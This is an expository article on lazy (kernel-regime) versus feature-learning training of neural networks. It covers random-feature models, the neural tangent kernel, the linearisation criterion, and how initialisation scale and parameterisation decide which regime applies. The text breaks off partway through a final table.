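# Lazy training in neural networks and what becomes of their random features

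## Networks, random features and the question of what training keeps

A neural network's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The network's features are the quantities its hidden units compute from an input. In the lazy regime (or kernel regime), the network fits the examples while its features stay almost exactly as they were at the random start. In the rich regime (or feature-learning regime), the features change substantially and come to depend on the data.

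The lazy regime has attracted theorists because a lazy network behaves like a linear model, and the mathematics of linear models is old and fairly complete. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a review of the field, describes a shift in interest from the lazy regime towards networks whose internal representations evolve. Both regimes start from the same random features, so it helps to know what those are before asking what becomes of them.

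### A two-layer network

Much of the theory concerns a small network with two layers of weights. It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (the pixel values of an image, say), and returns a single number:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x)$$

Each of the N terms belongs to one hidden unit, which has its own d weights, w_j. The unit multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds up the products to get w_j·x, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The N units form the hidden layer, and N is its width. The readout then combines the units' outputs in a weighted sum, with weights a_1 to a_N. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) also multiplies the sum by an output scale α, which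 doesn't let the network represent any new functions but strongly affects whether training is lazy.

Training reduces a loss, which measures the network's error. For n examples, each an input x_i with a desired output y_i, the usual loss is the average squared error, (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))². Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The starting weights are random because if every unit began with the same weights, every unit would receive the same updates, and the network would remain N copies of one unit.

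Unit j computes the feature σ(w_j·x), a function of the input x. Before training, this is a random feature, because the weights w_j are drawn at random without using the data. For a ReLU unit, w_j gives a random direction in input space. The feature is zero on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to w_j, and on the other side it grows linearly with distance from the plane.

(People also use "feature" in a more demanding way. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* reserves "feature learning" for neurons coming to represent things that matter to the task, such as curves, elements of grammar or cats. In the plain sense every unit has a feature from the start, useful or not.)

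### Two ways to fit the same four points

In one version of the XOR problem, the inputs are the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the desired output is +1 when the two coordinates agree and −1 when they differ. No weighted sum of the two coordinates can solve it, because the sum would have to be positive at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its value at one of these points is always the negative of its value at the other.

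Four ReLU units solve it if each has its weight vector aimed at a different one of the four points. Each unit then responds only to its own point, and the readout adds the outputs of the two units whose points have equal coordinates and subtracts the outputs of the other two.

But the hidden weights don't have to be specially chosen. If we draw a dozen weight vectors at random and keep them fixed, each of the four points produces a list of twelve activations. In all but about one draw in a thousand, the four lists are linearly independent, so some choice of readout weights gives exactly the four desired outputs. Training can therefore fit the examples either by turning the hidden units towards useful directions or by leaving them where they are and finding suitable readout weights.

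### The random-feature model

The random-feature model turns the second option into a method. It is a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay frozen at their random starting values, so training fits only the readout. Machine learning used hidden layers of randomly connected "associator units" from its earliest days, but the modern version goes back to *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007). That paper used two kinds of random features, neither of them ReLU units. One was a set of sinusoids with random frequencies. The other divided the input space into bins with randomly placed grids and recorded which bin an input fell into.

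Freezing the hidden layer makes training much easier. The output is then linear in the weights that can still change, so the squared loss is a convex function of them. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and a computer can find one by solving a system of linear equations. When all the weights are free, the loss is far from convex, and there are few guarantees that training will find a global minimum.

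In a second paper, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), Rahimi and Recht bounded the error of this shortcut. With n training examples and N random units, the fitted model's expected error on new data exceeds that of the best function in a certain class by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√N. The class contains only functions that put no more weight on any feature than a fixed multiple of the probability of drawing that feature. Random features therefore do well when the useful ones are not too rare. If a task depends on one very particular direction in a high-dimensional space, a random draw will probably miss it.

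They also compared the approach with AdaBoost, which picks features one at a time to fit the data. On three classification datasets, the random version needed more features to reach a similar accuracy, but it was between ten and a thousand times faster at any given error rate. Drawing a random feature takes almost no time, while searching for a good one is slow.

### Kernels

Rahimi and Recht had set out to speed up an existing family of methods, kernel machines. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. Any set of features gives rise to a kernel as well: compute the features of both inputs, multiply them pairwise and add up. For the hidden layer of a network this gives the feature kernel,

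$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')$$

where the factor 1/N turns the sum into an average over units. The blog post *neural tangent kernel* (2026) gives the intuition for ReLU units: inputs that point in similar directions activate mostly the same random units, and so come out as similar. The geometry makes this exact. Two inputs at an angle of θ degrees both activate a randomly directed ReLU unit with probability (180 − θ)/360, which is one half if they point the same way, a quarter if they are perpendicular and zero if they are opposite.

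A linear model on fixed features is always a kernel method, and the derivation is short. Put the features of the n training inputs into a matrix Φ, with one row for each input and one column for each unit, and scale every entry by 1/√N. Now choose readout weights a that minimise ‖y − Φa‖² + λ‖a‖², where the second term is a penalty on large weights (this is ridge regression). Misiakiewicz and Montanari write the solution in the form a = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. The entries of ΦΦᵀ are the kernel values between pairs of training inputs. Substituting a back into the model gives, for a new input x,

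$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,K(x, x_i), \qquad c = (\Phi\Phi^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}y$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs, as measured by the kernel, and any two sets of features with the same kernel give the same predictions. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the one that gradient descent reaches when the readout weights start at zero.

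The labels y therefore affect the coefficients c but not K, so the model's measure of similarity between inputs is fixed before training starts. A lazy network is a kernel method in the same sense, but its kernel, the tangent kernel, comes from a linear approximation to the whole network, not just the readout.

Randomness matters less as the network gets wider. Each feature is random, but the kernel is an average over N of them, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed function as N grows. Two very wide random-feature models with different random draws have almost no features in common but make nearly the same predictions. Rahimi and Recht worked in the other direction. They started from a kernel they wanted, worked out which distribution of random features would average to it, and drew a few hundred or a few thousand features to approximate the kernel with less computation.

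Rahimi and Recht's experiments show both the appeal and the risk of fitting a linear model to fixed random features. On a census dataset of 18,000 examples, 500 random sinusoids with a linear fit reached an error of 5% in 36 seconds, while an exact kernel machine took 13 minutes and reached 9%. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, 5,000 random sinusoids had an error of 11.6%. Random bins reached 2.2% on the same data in 25 minutes, and the exact kernel machine needed 44 hours to match them. Rahimi and Recht attribute the difference to the task, which rewards memorising local neighbourhoods, which bins preserve explicitly. The fitting procedure was the same for both kinds of feature, so the gap came from the choice of features, which was made before fitting began.

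### Accuracy on new data

A model with many random features can easily fit its training examples. In the lecture notes *Random Feature Machines, a.k.a. Random Kitchen Sinks*, a standard linear classifier on random features correctly classifies all 200 of its training points, 100 in each class. That alone is little evidence that it would classify new points correctly.

The goal is usually generalisation, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) defines as accurate prediction on new data from the same underlying distribution as the training data. With squared error, the measure is the expected value of (y − f(x))² over a fresh example (x, y). In practice, one estimates this by holding some examples out of training from the start and computing the average error on them at the end. This is in-distribution generalisation, and "test accuracy" without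 further comment nearly always refers to it.

Out-of-distribution generalisation, or performance on shifted data, is different from in-distribution accuracy. The test inputs come from a different source than the training inputs, such as a new camera, or from a region of the input space that training never covered. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports an experiment that trained lazy and rich networks on an XOR task with continuous inputs, but left a patch of the input region out of training. Only the rich networks gave correct answers inside the patch. This shows an advantage at extrapolation, but it does not measure in-distribution accuracy, because the lazy networks could still do just as well on fresh inputs from the part of the region they had trained on.

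### Recombining features or changing them

Ordinary training updates all the weights at once, so nobody decides in advance whether the hidden layer will move. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) shows both outcomes in a network of 200 ReLU units trained to imitate a smaller network of three. Its two training runs differ in output scale. In one run, the hidden weights grow and gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses. In the other, they barely move, but the loss still falls. The paper compares the first run to plastic deformation, which alters a material's internal structure, and the second to elastic deformation, which preserves it.

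Lavie and colleagues note that when a network's initial kernel is a poor match for the task, adapting the representation instead of keeping the random features can substantially reduce the number of examples it needs. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies this in a task where the network judges whether two inputs are the same or different. Rich networks learn the comparison itself. Lazier networks need more training examples because they rely on statistical differences between "same" and "different" pairs, which become harder to exploit as the dimension of the inputs changes. A lazy network may still learn the task with enough data.

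Changing the features has drawbacks too. The training problem is no longer convex, so most of the theory no longer applies. This matters more to theorists than to engineers, because gradient descent still seems to find very good solutions in practice. Changing the features also loses information. In the XOR experiments, the rich networks learned to ignore inputs that were irrelevant to the answer, while the lazy ones kept projecting every input at random into a high-dimensional hidden space. Ignoring those inputs makes sense for one task, but if a later task depends on them, the network that discarded them is worse placed than the one that never specialised.

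*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) points out that networks can perform well with negligible changes to their weights, which raises the question of whether they must change their features to do well. It also argues that the split into lazy and rich regimes is too coarse to describe what features a network has learned. Lazy training also occurs outside toy models. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training an already trained model a little further on a new task) takes place in a nearly linear regime.

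## How lazy training works

A lazy network can fit its examples with nearly unchanged features only if very small changes to its individual weights together have a large effect on its output. Training is lazy when the first-order Taylor expansion of the output around the initial weights stays accurate until training stops.

### The linearised model

Write θ for the list of all the network's weights, hidden and readout together, and θ₀ for their random starting values. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the output on input x changes as that weight changes. Multiplying each rate by the change in its weight and adding up gives the linearised model,

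$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This model is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x, because the gradient depends on x in complicated ways. The gradient entries serve as its features, as the activations did in the random-feature model. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) describes them as random at initialisation and frozen from then on, so that training amounts to linear regression on them. There are many more of them than activations, for example 785,000 compared with 1,000 in a two-layer network with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units.

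### The tangent kernel and the speed of learning

Suppose that training takes very small gradient steps, so that we can treat it as continuous motion, and that the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Let r_i = f(x_i) − y_i be the current error on example i. The weights then move at the rate −Σ r_i ∇f(x_i; θ), and by the chain rule the output on any input x changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x,x_i)\,r_i, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta)$$

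The tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. If it is large and positive, correcting an error on x′ moves the output on x in the same direction as the output on x′, and if it is zero, the step doesn't change the output on x.

The equation is exact for any differentiable network, but it is hard to solve because K depends on the weights, which change during training. In the linearised model the gradient is fixed, so K is fixed too. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the converse also holds, so the tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights.

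With K fixed, the equation becomes easy. Collect the n errors into a vector r and the kernel values between training inputs into an n × n matrix K. Then dr/dt = −Kr. The matrix has n perpendicular eigenvectors, which are patterns of error across the training set, and each has an eigenvalue λ_k ≥ 0. The part of the error that lies along the k-th pattern shrinks independently of all the others:

$$r_k(t) = e^{-\lambda_k t}\,r_k(0)$$

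Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear quickly, patterns with small ones linger, and a pattern with eigenvalue zero never shrinks at all.

In a training set of two inputs, where each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other, the eigenvalue is 1.9 for an error that both examples share and 0.1 for errors of opposite sign. The network therefore takes nineteen times as long to learn the difference between the two targets as to learn their average. If it starts with an error of 1 on the first example and 0 on the second, that is a shared error of 0.5 plus an opposite error of ±0.5. By time 3 the shared part has shrunk to 0.3% of its original size, but 74% of the opposite part is left. The errors are now about 0.37 and −0.37, so training has temporarily increased the error on the second example.

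The same spread appears in real data. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), the paper that introduced the tangent kernel, reports the kernel's three largest eigenvalues on 512 images of handwritten digits. The largest was 0.0457, for a pattern that was almost constant across the images, and the next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078. A network with this kernel would correct its average output about 42 times as fast as it learned the next pattern. Jacot and colleagues took this as a reason to stop training early, since the patterns learned slowly are typically noisier. The tendency to learn patterns with larger eigenvalues faster is commonly called spectral bias, as in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026).

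The fixed kernel also determines the outputs on inputs outside the training set. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, write the solution compactly. If X stands for the training inputs, y for their targets and f₀ for the network's initial function, then

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\left(I - e^{-tK}\right)\left(y - f_0(X)\right)$$

As t grows, the exponential vanishes and the formula becomes ridge regression with the penalty λ taken to zero, except that the regression fits the gap between the targets and the initial outputs.

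### Infinitely wide networks

Ordinary neural networks are not exactly linear in their weights, but Jacot and colleagues proved that a fully connected network approaches linearity as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, the tangent kernel at initialisation doesn't depend on the random draw of the weights, only on their variance, the network's depth and the activation function. They also proved that the kernel then stays constant during training. This proof assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, though they thought the assumption was probably unnecessary.

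Their experiments used ReLU networks anyway. After 200 training steps, the kernel of a network with 500 units per layer had visibly grown, while the kernel of one with 10,000 units had stayed almost fixed. Another test used a target that differed from the initial function by a single eigenvector. In the infinite limit, the network's function should move to such a target in a straight line. They tested widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider networks strayed less from the line.

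### A criterion for finite networks

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that width was not essential and that the behaviour comes from a choice of scale. They gave a criterion that applies to any smooth model. Write h(θ) for the model's outputs on the training data, y* for the targets, Dh for the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²h for the second derivatives. Training with squared error is lazy if

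$$\kappa = \|h(\theta_0)-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

The three factors make sense if we follow the weights on their way to a solution. ‖h(θ₀) − y*‖ is the distance that the outputs have to cover. Outputs change by at most ‖Dh‖ for each unit of distance in weight space, so the weights must travel at least ‖h(θ₀) − y*‖/‖Dh‖. On the way, the derivatives change at a rate of up to ‖D²h‖, so we multiply by that. Dividing by ‖Dh‖ once more turns the result into a relative change. So κ estimates the fraction by which the derivatives change over the course of training, and if that fraction is tiny, the linearised model remains a good description. (Chizat and colleagues get the same expression from a single gradient step, by requiring that the loss fall by a much larger fraction than the derivatives change.)

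The estimate uses the shortest distance that could be enough. The weights must move farther to correct error patterns with small eigenvalues, so a small κ doesn't guarantee a linear path to a perfect fit. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a stricter condition for this. The derivatives must change by no more than a quarter of the smallest singular value of Dh, which is the slope in the least responsive direction, over the distance the linearised model needs to fit every example. An exact fit then exists close to the linearised one. The condition κ ≪ 1 is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, so a network with a large κ may still be lazy.

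Now multiply the model by an output scale α. The first derivatives grow by α, so their squared norm grows by α², while the second derivatives grow only by α. This gives

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\|\alpha h(\theta_0)-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|^2}$$

If the initial output is zero, the distance factor is ‖y*‖, and κ falls as 1/α. A model with a larger multiplier α needs smaller weight changes to produce the same change in output, and any smooth function is closer to linear over smaller distances.

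Liu and colleagues object that scaling doesn't explain why very wide networks are lazy. In these networks, the initial outputs and the targets are both of ordinary size, so the distance factor isn't small, and κ is small because the second derivatives shrink relative to the first. Multiplying the output by α is equivalent to dividing the targets by α, which nobody does in practice. The criterion still holds, since κ is small in both cases, but scale and width make it small through different mechanisms.

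### A model with two weights

The smallest model that shows all this has one hidden weight w, one readout weight a and no activation function:

$$f = a\,w - s^2$$

Both weights, a and w, start at s, so subtracting s² makes the initial output zero. The weights have equal gradients when they are equal, so they stay equal throughout training. They stop changing when the output reaches its target of 1. At that point a·w = 1 + s², so each weight equals √(1 + s²).

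The gradient of f is (w, a), so the tangent kernel is w² + a². It starts at 2s² and ends at 2(1 + s²), growing by a factor of 1 + 1/s². The distance factor in κ is 1, the norm of the second derivative is 1 and ‖Dh‖² is 2s², so κ = 1/(2s²). The linearised model is s(a − s) + s(w − s), and it reaches the target when both weights equal s + 1/(2s).

| Starting weight s | κ | Final weight | Growth of the weight | Growth of the tangent kernel | Final weight in the linearised model |
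|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 10.05 | 0.5% | × 1.01 | 10.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 41% | × 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1.005 | 905% | × 101 | 5.1 |

All three versions end up with the same output. With s = 10, the weights barely move, and the linearised model predicts where they stop almost exactly. With s = 0.1, the weights grow tenfold, and the linearised model predicts their final value poorly. Putting its prediction of 5.1 into the real model gives an output of 26 instead of 1.

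The starting size s acts as an output scale. With the weights measured in units of their starting value (a = s·a′ and w = s·w′), the model becomes s²(a′w′ − 1), where a′ and w′ both start at 1. So α = s², and κ = 1/(2α). The starting size also sets the output scale in a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, because multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by s². This is why large initial weights tend to make a network lazy and small ones tend to make it learn features.

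### How close the lazy path stays to the linear one

Chizat and colleagues turned the criterion into theorems about gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent. They divide the loss by α², which doesn't change the best weights but keeps the speed of training comparable. (Without it, a tangent kernel α² times as large would make the outputs move α² times as fast.) If the initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time

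- the weights move by at most O(1/α) from their starting values,
- the weights differ from those of the linearised model by at most O(1/α²),
- the outputs differ from those of the linearised model by at most O(1/α).

With a multiplier of α, the outputs can move a fixed distance while the weights move only O(1/α). Because the weights move so little, the derivatives change by only O(1/α), and so does the tangent kernel. This change makes the outputs differ from the linearized model's by O(1/α). The resulting error in the weights is smaller by another factor of 1/α, so it is only O(1/α²). The linear approximation is good because this error vanishes faster than the movement as α grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the similar structure of proofs for wide networks as a bootstrap, in which one assumes a stable kernel, deduces that the weights move little, and uses this to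 justify the assumption.

The two-weight model follows these rates. Raising α from 10 to 100 cuts the movement, measured in units of the starting weight, from 0.049 to 0.0050, roughly tenfold. It cuts the gap to the linearised solution from 0.0012 to 0.000012, roughly a hundredfold.

In the general theorem, the constants hidden in the O(·) grow exponentially with training time. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues prove a better bound on the output gap, which grows with the square of the number of steps. For strongly convex losses, such as squared error, they remove the dependence on time altogether when the network is over-parameterised, meaning that small weight changes can produce any desired change in the training outputs. The gap between the weights is then O(log α/α²) at all times. Without over-parameterisation, a lazy network still converges, but possibly to a local minimum, even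 if better weights exist further away.

The network's weights stay close to those of the linearised model, so its predictions on new inputs do too, and the gap shrinks to zero as α grows. A sufficiently lazy network therefore has the same in-distribution generalisation as its linearised model. A bound on the training outputs alone would not be enough to show this.

### Why the initial output should be near zero

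All of these rates assume the network starts with an output of zero. Otherwise, a large α also magnifies the initial output, and training first has to undo it. In the formula for κ, the distance ‖αh(θ₀) − y*‖ then grows in proportion to α and cancels the 1/α in front.

Without the −s² term, the two-weight model with s = 10 starts with an output of 100. The target is still 1, so both weights must fall from 10 to 1, and the tangent kernel falls from 200 to 2. κ is 0.495 instead of 0.005. Increasing s further doesn't help, because κ levels off at one half.

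Random initial weights almost never give an output of exactly zero, but Chizat and colleagues use two simple ways to get one. The first, symmetrised initialisation, gives half of the hidden units random weights and pairs each remaining unit with one of these, copying its hidden weights and taking the opposite readout weight. The outputs of each pair cancel on every input. Their contributions to the tangent kernel don't cancel, because each contribution is a product of two gradients and a flipped sign appears in both. The first training step separates the pair by moving their hidden weights in opposite directions. The second way, centring, trains h(θ) − h(θ₀), which subtracts a frozen copy of the initial network and leaves the derivatives unchanged. The −s² in the two-weight model is an example of centring.

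Starting near zero also helps on new inputs. In the solution for a fixed kernel, training removes the effect of f₀(x) on the training examples, but elsewhere a remnant of this random initial function stays in the predictions permanently. Jacot and colleagues show that in the infinite-width limit the remnant is a random function with mean zero, which vanishes only at the training points. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, studied how the remnant affects a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input, for quadratic target functions and unlimited data. Random two-layer networks can be very sensitive to such changes, and the linearised models that keep the initial output can inherit this sensitivity.

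### The random-feature part and the tangent part

For the two-layer network of the previous section, with output scale α, we can write out the linearised model in full. A superscript 0 marks initial values, and σ′ is the slope of the activation function:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \underbrace{\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{N}(a_j-a_j^0)\,\sigma(w_j^0\cdot x)}_{\text{random-feature part}} + \underbrace{\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j^0\,\big((w_j-w_j^0)\cdot x\big)\,\sigma'(w_j^0\cdot x)}_{\text{tangent part}}$$

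Changes to the readout produce the random-feature part, which is exactly the random-feature model with N adjustable coefficients. Small changes to the hidden weights produce the tangent part, which has N·d coefficients. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) treats the two as separate models, partly because the tangent part has many more coefficients when the input dimension d is large.

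With ReLU units, the slope σ′ is 1 where a unit is active and 0 where it isn't. In the random-feature part, training can only rescale each unit's contribution or flip its sign. In the tangent part, each unit contributes a linear function of the input on one side of a fixed, randomly placed plane and zero on the other, and training can choose any linear function for each unit.

The tangent kernel splits in the same way. With α = 1/√N,

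$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma(w_j^0\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j^0\cdot x') + \frac{x\cdot x'}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(a_j^0)^2\,\sigma'(w_j^0\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j^0\cdot x')$$

The first sum is the feature kernel, and the second is the tangent part. For ReLU units, σ′σ′ is 1 when both inputs activate the unit and 0 otherwise, so the tangent part adds up the squared readout weights of the units that both inputs activate, multiplied by x·x′. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, a very wide ReLU layer with standard normal weights gives 0.16 for the feature kernel and zero for the tangent part. For identical inputs of length 1, each part is 0.5.

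*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the tangent kernel is richer than a pure random-feature kernel, but that a lazy network is still a fixed-feature model. The hidden weights help fit the data, but only through directions of change set by the random initialisation.

### How small changes add up

Hidden units can contribute to the fit even though none changes noticeably, because their changes are coordinated while their initial values are random.

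Suppose a network has N = 10,000 hidden units, random readout weights of +1 or −1, activations of about 1, and a factor of 1/√N = 1/100 in front of the sum. At the start, the random signs mostly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of 100 and the output is about 1. If training then changes each activation by 0.01, upwards where the readout weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every unit raises the sum by 0.01. The sum rises by 100 and the output by 1. This change is about as large as the initial output, but each activation has changed by only about 1%. Gradient descent coordinates the changes this way because the gradient for each unit's hidden weights is proportional to its readout weight.

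In a wide network of this kind, each weight changes by about 1/√N, where N is the width. But Liu and colleagues point out that the length of the whole vector of changes, θ − θ₀, doesn't shrink with width, because the output has to change by a fixed amount and the gradient has a bounded length. They conclude that small changes in individual weights cannot explain why the tangent kernel stays constant. As a counterexample, they apply a nonlinear function φ to the output f of a wide network. With the same weights and weight changes, the tangent kernel is now φ′(f)² times the old one. Since f changes substantially during training, so does the kernel. Small weight changes produce lazy training only if the network's second derivatives are small enough.

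In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) report that in their experiments, the change in each hidden unit's activation vanished as width grew, but the combined size of all the changes did not. They take this as evidence that the split between lazy training and feature learning is too simple. Whether the combined change counts as feature learning depends on what we compare it with. In the example above, the vector of 10,000 changes has length 1, but the vector of activations has length 100. The combined change is big enough to fit the data but too small to alter the feature kernel, which averages over all the units.

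Chaudhari and Moura measured how much the tangent kernel changes in ReLU networks when they trained only the biases, the constants added to each unit's input before the ReLU. Here the kernel depends only on which units are active for which inputs, so it changes only when a unit switches on or off. As they widened the network from 256 to 16,384 units, the number of units that switched during training rose from 32 to 231 per training input, but fell from 12.5% to 1.4% as a fraction of the layer. The relative change in the kernel fell from 6.5% to 0.28%. They also compared the trained network with a linear model that kept every unit's initial on/off state. On test inputs, the difference between their predictions fell from 17% to 1.5% of how much training had changed the linear model's predictions.

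## Which initialisations make a network lazy

Multiplying all of a network's initial weights by a large number makes the network lazy, and multiplying them by a small number makes it learn features. The previous section showed why for a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, where multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by s². With L layers of weights the factor is s^L, so doubling the weights of a five-layer network multiplies its output by 32. This factor acts as the output scale α, and a large α makes training lazy if the initial output is near zero.

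Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 ReLU units in both the lazy and rich regimes. The network's output is a sum over the hidden units multiplied by α/200, with α = 30 in the lazy run and α = 0.1 in the rich one.

### What happens from very small weights

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, study a model simple enough to solve exactly. For each input coordinate it has two weights, a and b, whose product has to reach a target S. If both weights start at a small value ε and the input coordinate has variance 1, then

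$$a(t)\,b(t) = \frac{S}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{\varepsilon^2} - 1\right)e^{-2St}}$$

At first the weights barely change, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. As they grow, each speeds up the other's growth, and the product rises abruptly to the target S. With ε = 0.1, a target of 1 is half learned at time 2.3 and a target of 0.5 at time 3.9. With ε = 0.001, the times are 6.9 and 13.1. Smaller initial weights delay learning of both targets and widen the gap between the two times. With ε = 0.001 and S = 1, the weights also grow by a factor of 1,000. In a lazy network, by contrast, the error starts to shrink exponentially straight away.

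*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same behaviour well beyond this model. It proves that when the weights are near zero, many kinds of layer (ordinary hidden layers with smooth activation functions, convolutions, attention layers and mixtures of experts) reduce to the same quadratic function of the weights, apart from a matrix that depends on the architecture. The network then learns features one after another, with plateaus in between that get longer as the initial weights get smaller.

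Small overall scale at initialisation is not the cause of lazy training in wide networks, in networks whose output starts near zero or in networks with a weak readout, though people sometimes name it as one. Something small does accompany laziness in each of these cases.

### Small weights in a wide network

Common initialisation rules give each weight a random value of size about 1/√(number of inputs to the unit), which keeps a unit's total input about the same size however wide the network is. In a two-layer network with N = 10,000 hidden units, each readout weight is then about 0.01. With a million units, each is about 0.001, and the network is lazier. Looking at one weight at a time, smaller weights seem to make the network lazy.

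But there are also more weights, and in the earlier example with 10,000 units, coordinated changes of about 1% in each unit were enough to change the output by 1. Laziness depends on the combined scale, which is N times the size of one unit's contribution. Under the usual rules this scale is √N, so it grows with width even though each weight shrinks.

Li, Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, proved a version of this for networks of any depth. Their measure of the initial output scale grows like √N in the standard theory of the tangent kernel. They showed that growth like any positive power of N is enough for lazy training, however the initialisation divides the scale between the layers. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover the ReLU.

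Depth works in a similar way. A residual network adds each layer's output, multiplied by some factor, to a running total. If it has L layers and the factor is 1/L, each layer must change noticeably for the layers' coordinated changes to add up to a change of ordinary size. With a larger factor, each layer can change less. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) summarises a phase diagram by Chizat for layers with independent random weights. With factors between 1/L and 1/√L, the movement of each layer's weights shrinks to zero as the network gets deeper. At exactly 1/√L, a scaling argument suggests that the movement still shrinks to zero, but the limiting dynamics are different, so the paper calls this case "locally linearized" instead of "lazy".

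### A small initial output

The theorems about lazy training assume that the output starts near zero. This doesn't require small weights, because symmetrised initialisation and centring, the two methods described earlier, give a zero output with weights of any size.

A network's initial output can also be small because the factor in front of its sum is small, and such a network learns features. With N = 10,000 random contributions of size 1, the initial output is about 1 if the factor is 1/√N and about 0.01 if it is 1/N. Karkada (2024) argues in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (µP) regimes* that an infinitely wide network can learn features *only* if its initial output is small. A near-zero output is therefore compatible with either regime, and we have to know why it is small to tell which one applies.

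### A small readout

In a two-layer network, the gradient of a hidden unit's weights is proportional to its readout weight a_j, and the gradient of a_j is proportional to the unit's activation. If the readout weights are much smaller than the hidden ones, the readout learns quickly and the hidden layer hardly moves.

Suppose that 10,000 hidden units have activations of about 1, all readout weights start at zero, and there is no extra factor in front of the sum. Initially, the output and the product of the two layers' scales are both zero. Yet each readout weight has to change by only 0.0001 to raise the output by 1. The hidden weights' gradients stay tiny because they are proportional to the readout weights. Training this network is therefore practically the same as fitting a random-feature model.

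Here a small initialisation makes the network lazy only because the hidden weights remain large by comparison. Shrinking the initial weights of both layers far enough makes the network learn features.

### Output factors and learning rates in wide networks

A parameterisation is a rule for how the initial weights, output factor and learning rate change with width. For a two-layer network with weights of ordinary size, the two standard choices differ only in the factor in front of the sum over the N hidden units. The NTK parameterisation uses 1/√N, which gives a combined scale of √N, so the network becomes lazier as it widens. The mean-field parameterisation uses 1/N, which keeps the combined scale at 1, so the features keep moving at any width. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) extends the mean-field parameterisation to deep networks.

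The learning rate has to change along with the output factor α. Dividing the learning rate by α² keeps the speed of training comparable, and has the same effect as dividing the loss by α², as Chizat and colleagues do. The hidden weights then move 1/α times as far as they would with α = 1, at least while the linear approximation holds.

Karkada studies a linear network with three layers of weights and requires that it train well at large width. Each step must change the output by an amount comparable to the error, every layer's update must help reduce the loss, and no layer may be effectively frozen. Once he also fixes the size of the initial activations, the only remaining choice is the size of the change in the hidden representation. He writes this as N^r, where the richness r runs from 0 to 1/2. If r is below 0, the initial outputs blow up as the network widens. If r is above 1/2, the updates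 magnify the gradients until training becomes unstable.

One can reach any point on this scale by starting from an NTK network and multiplying its output by α = N^−r. For N = 10,000, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Richness r | Output scale α | Learning rate 1/α² | Whole factor in front of the last sum | Initial output | Relative change in hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
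| 1/4 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
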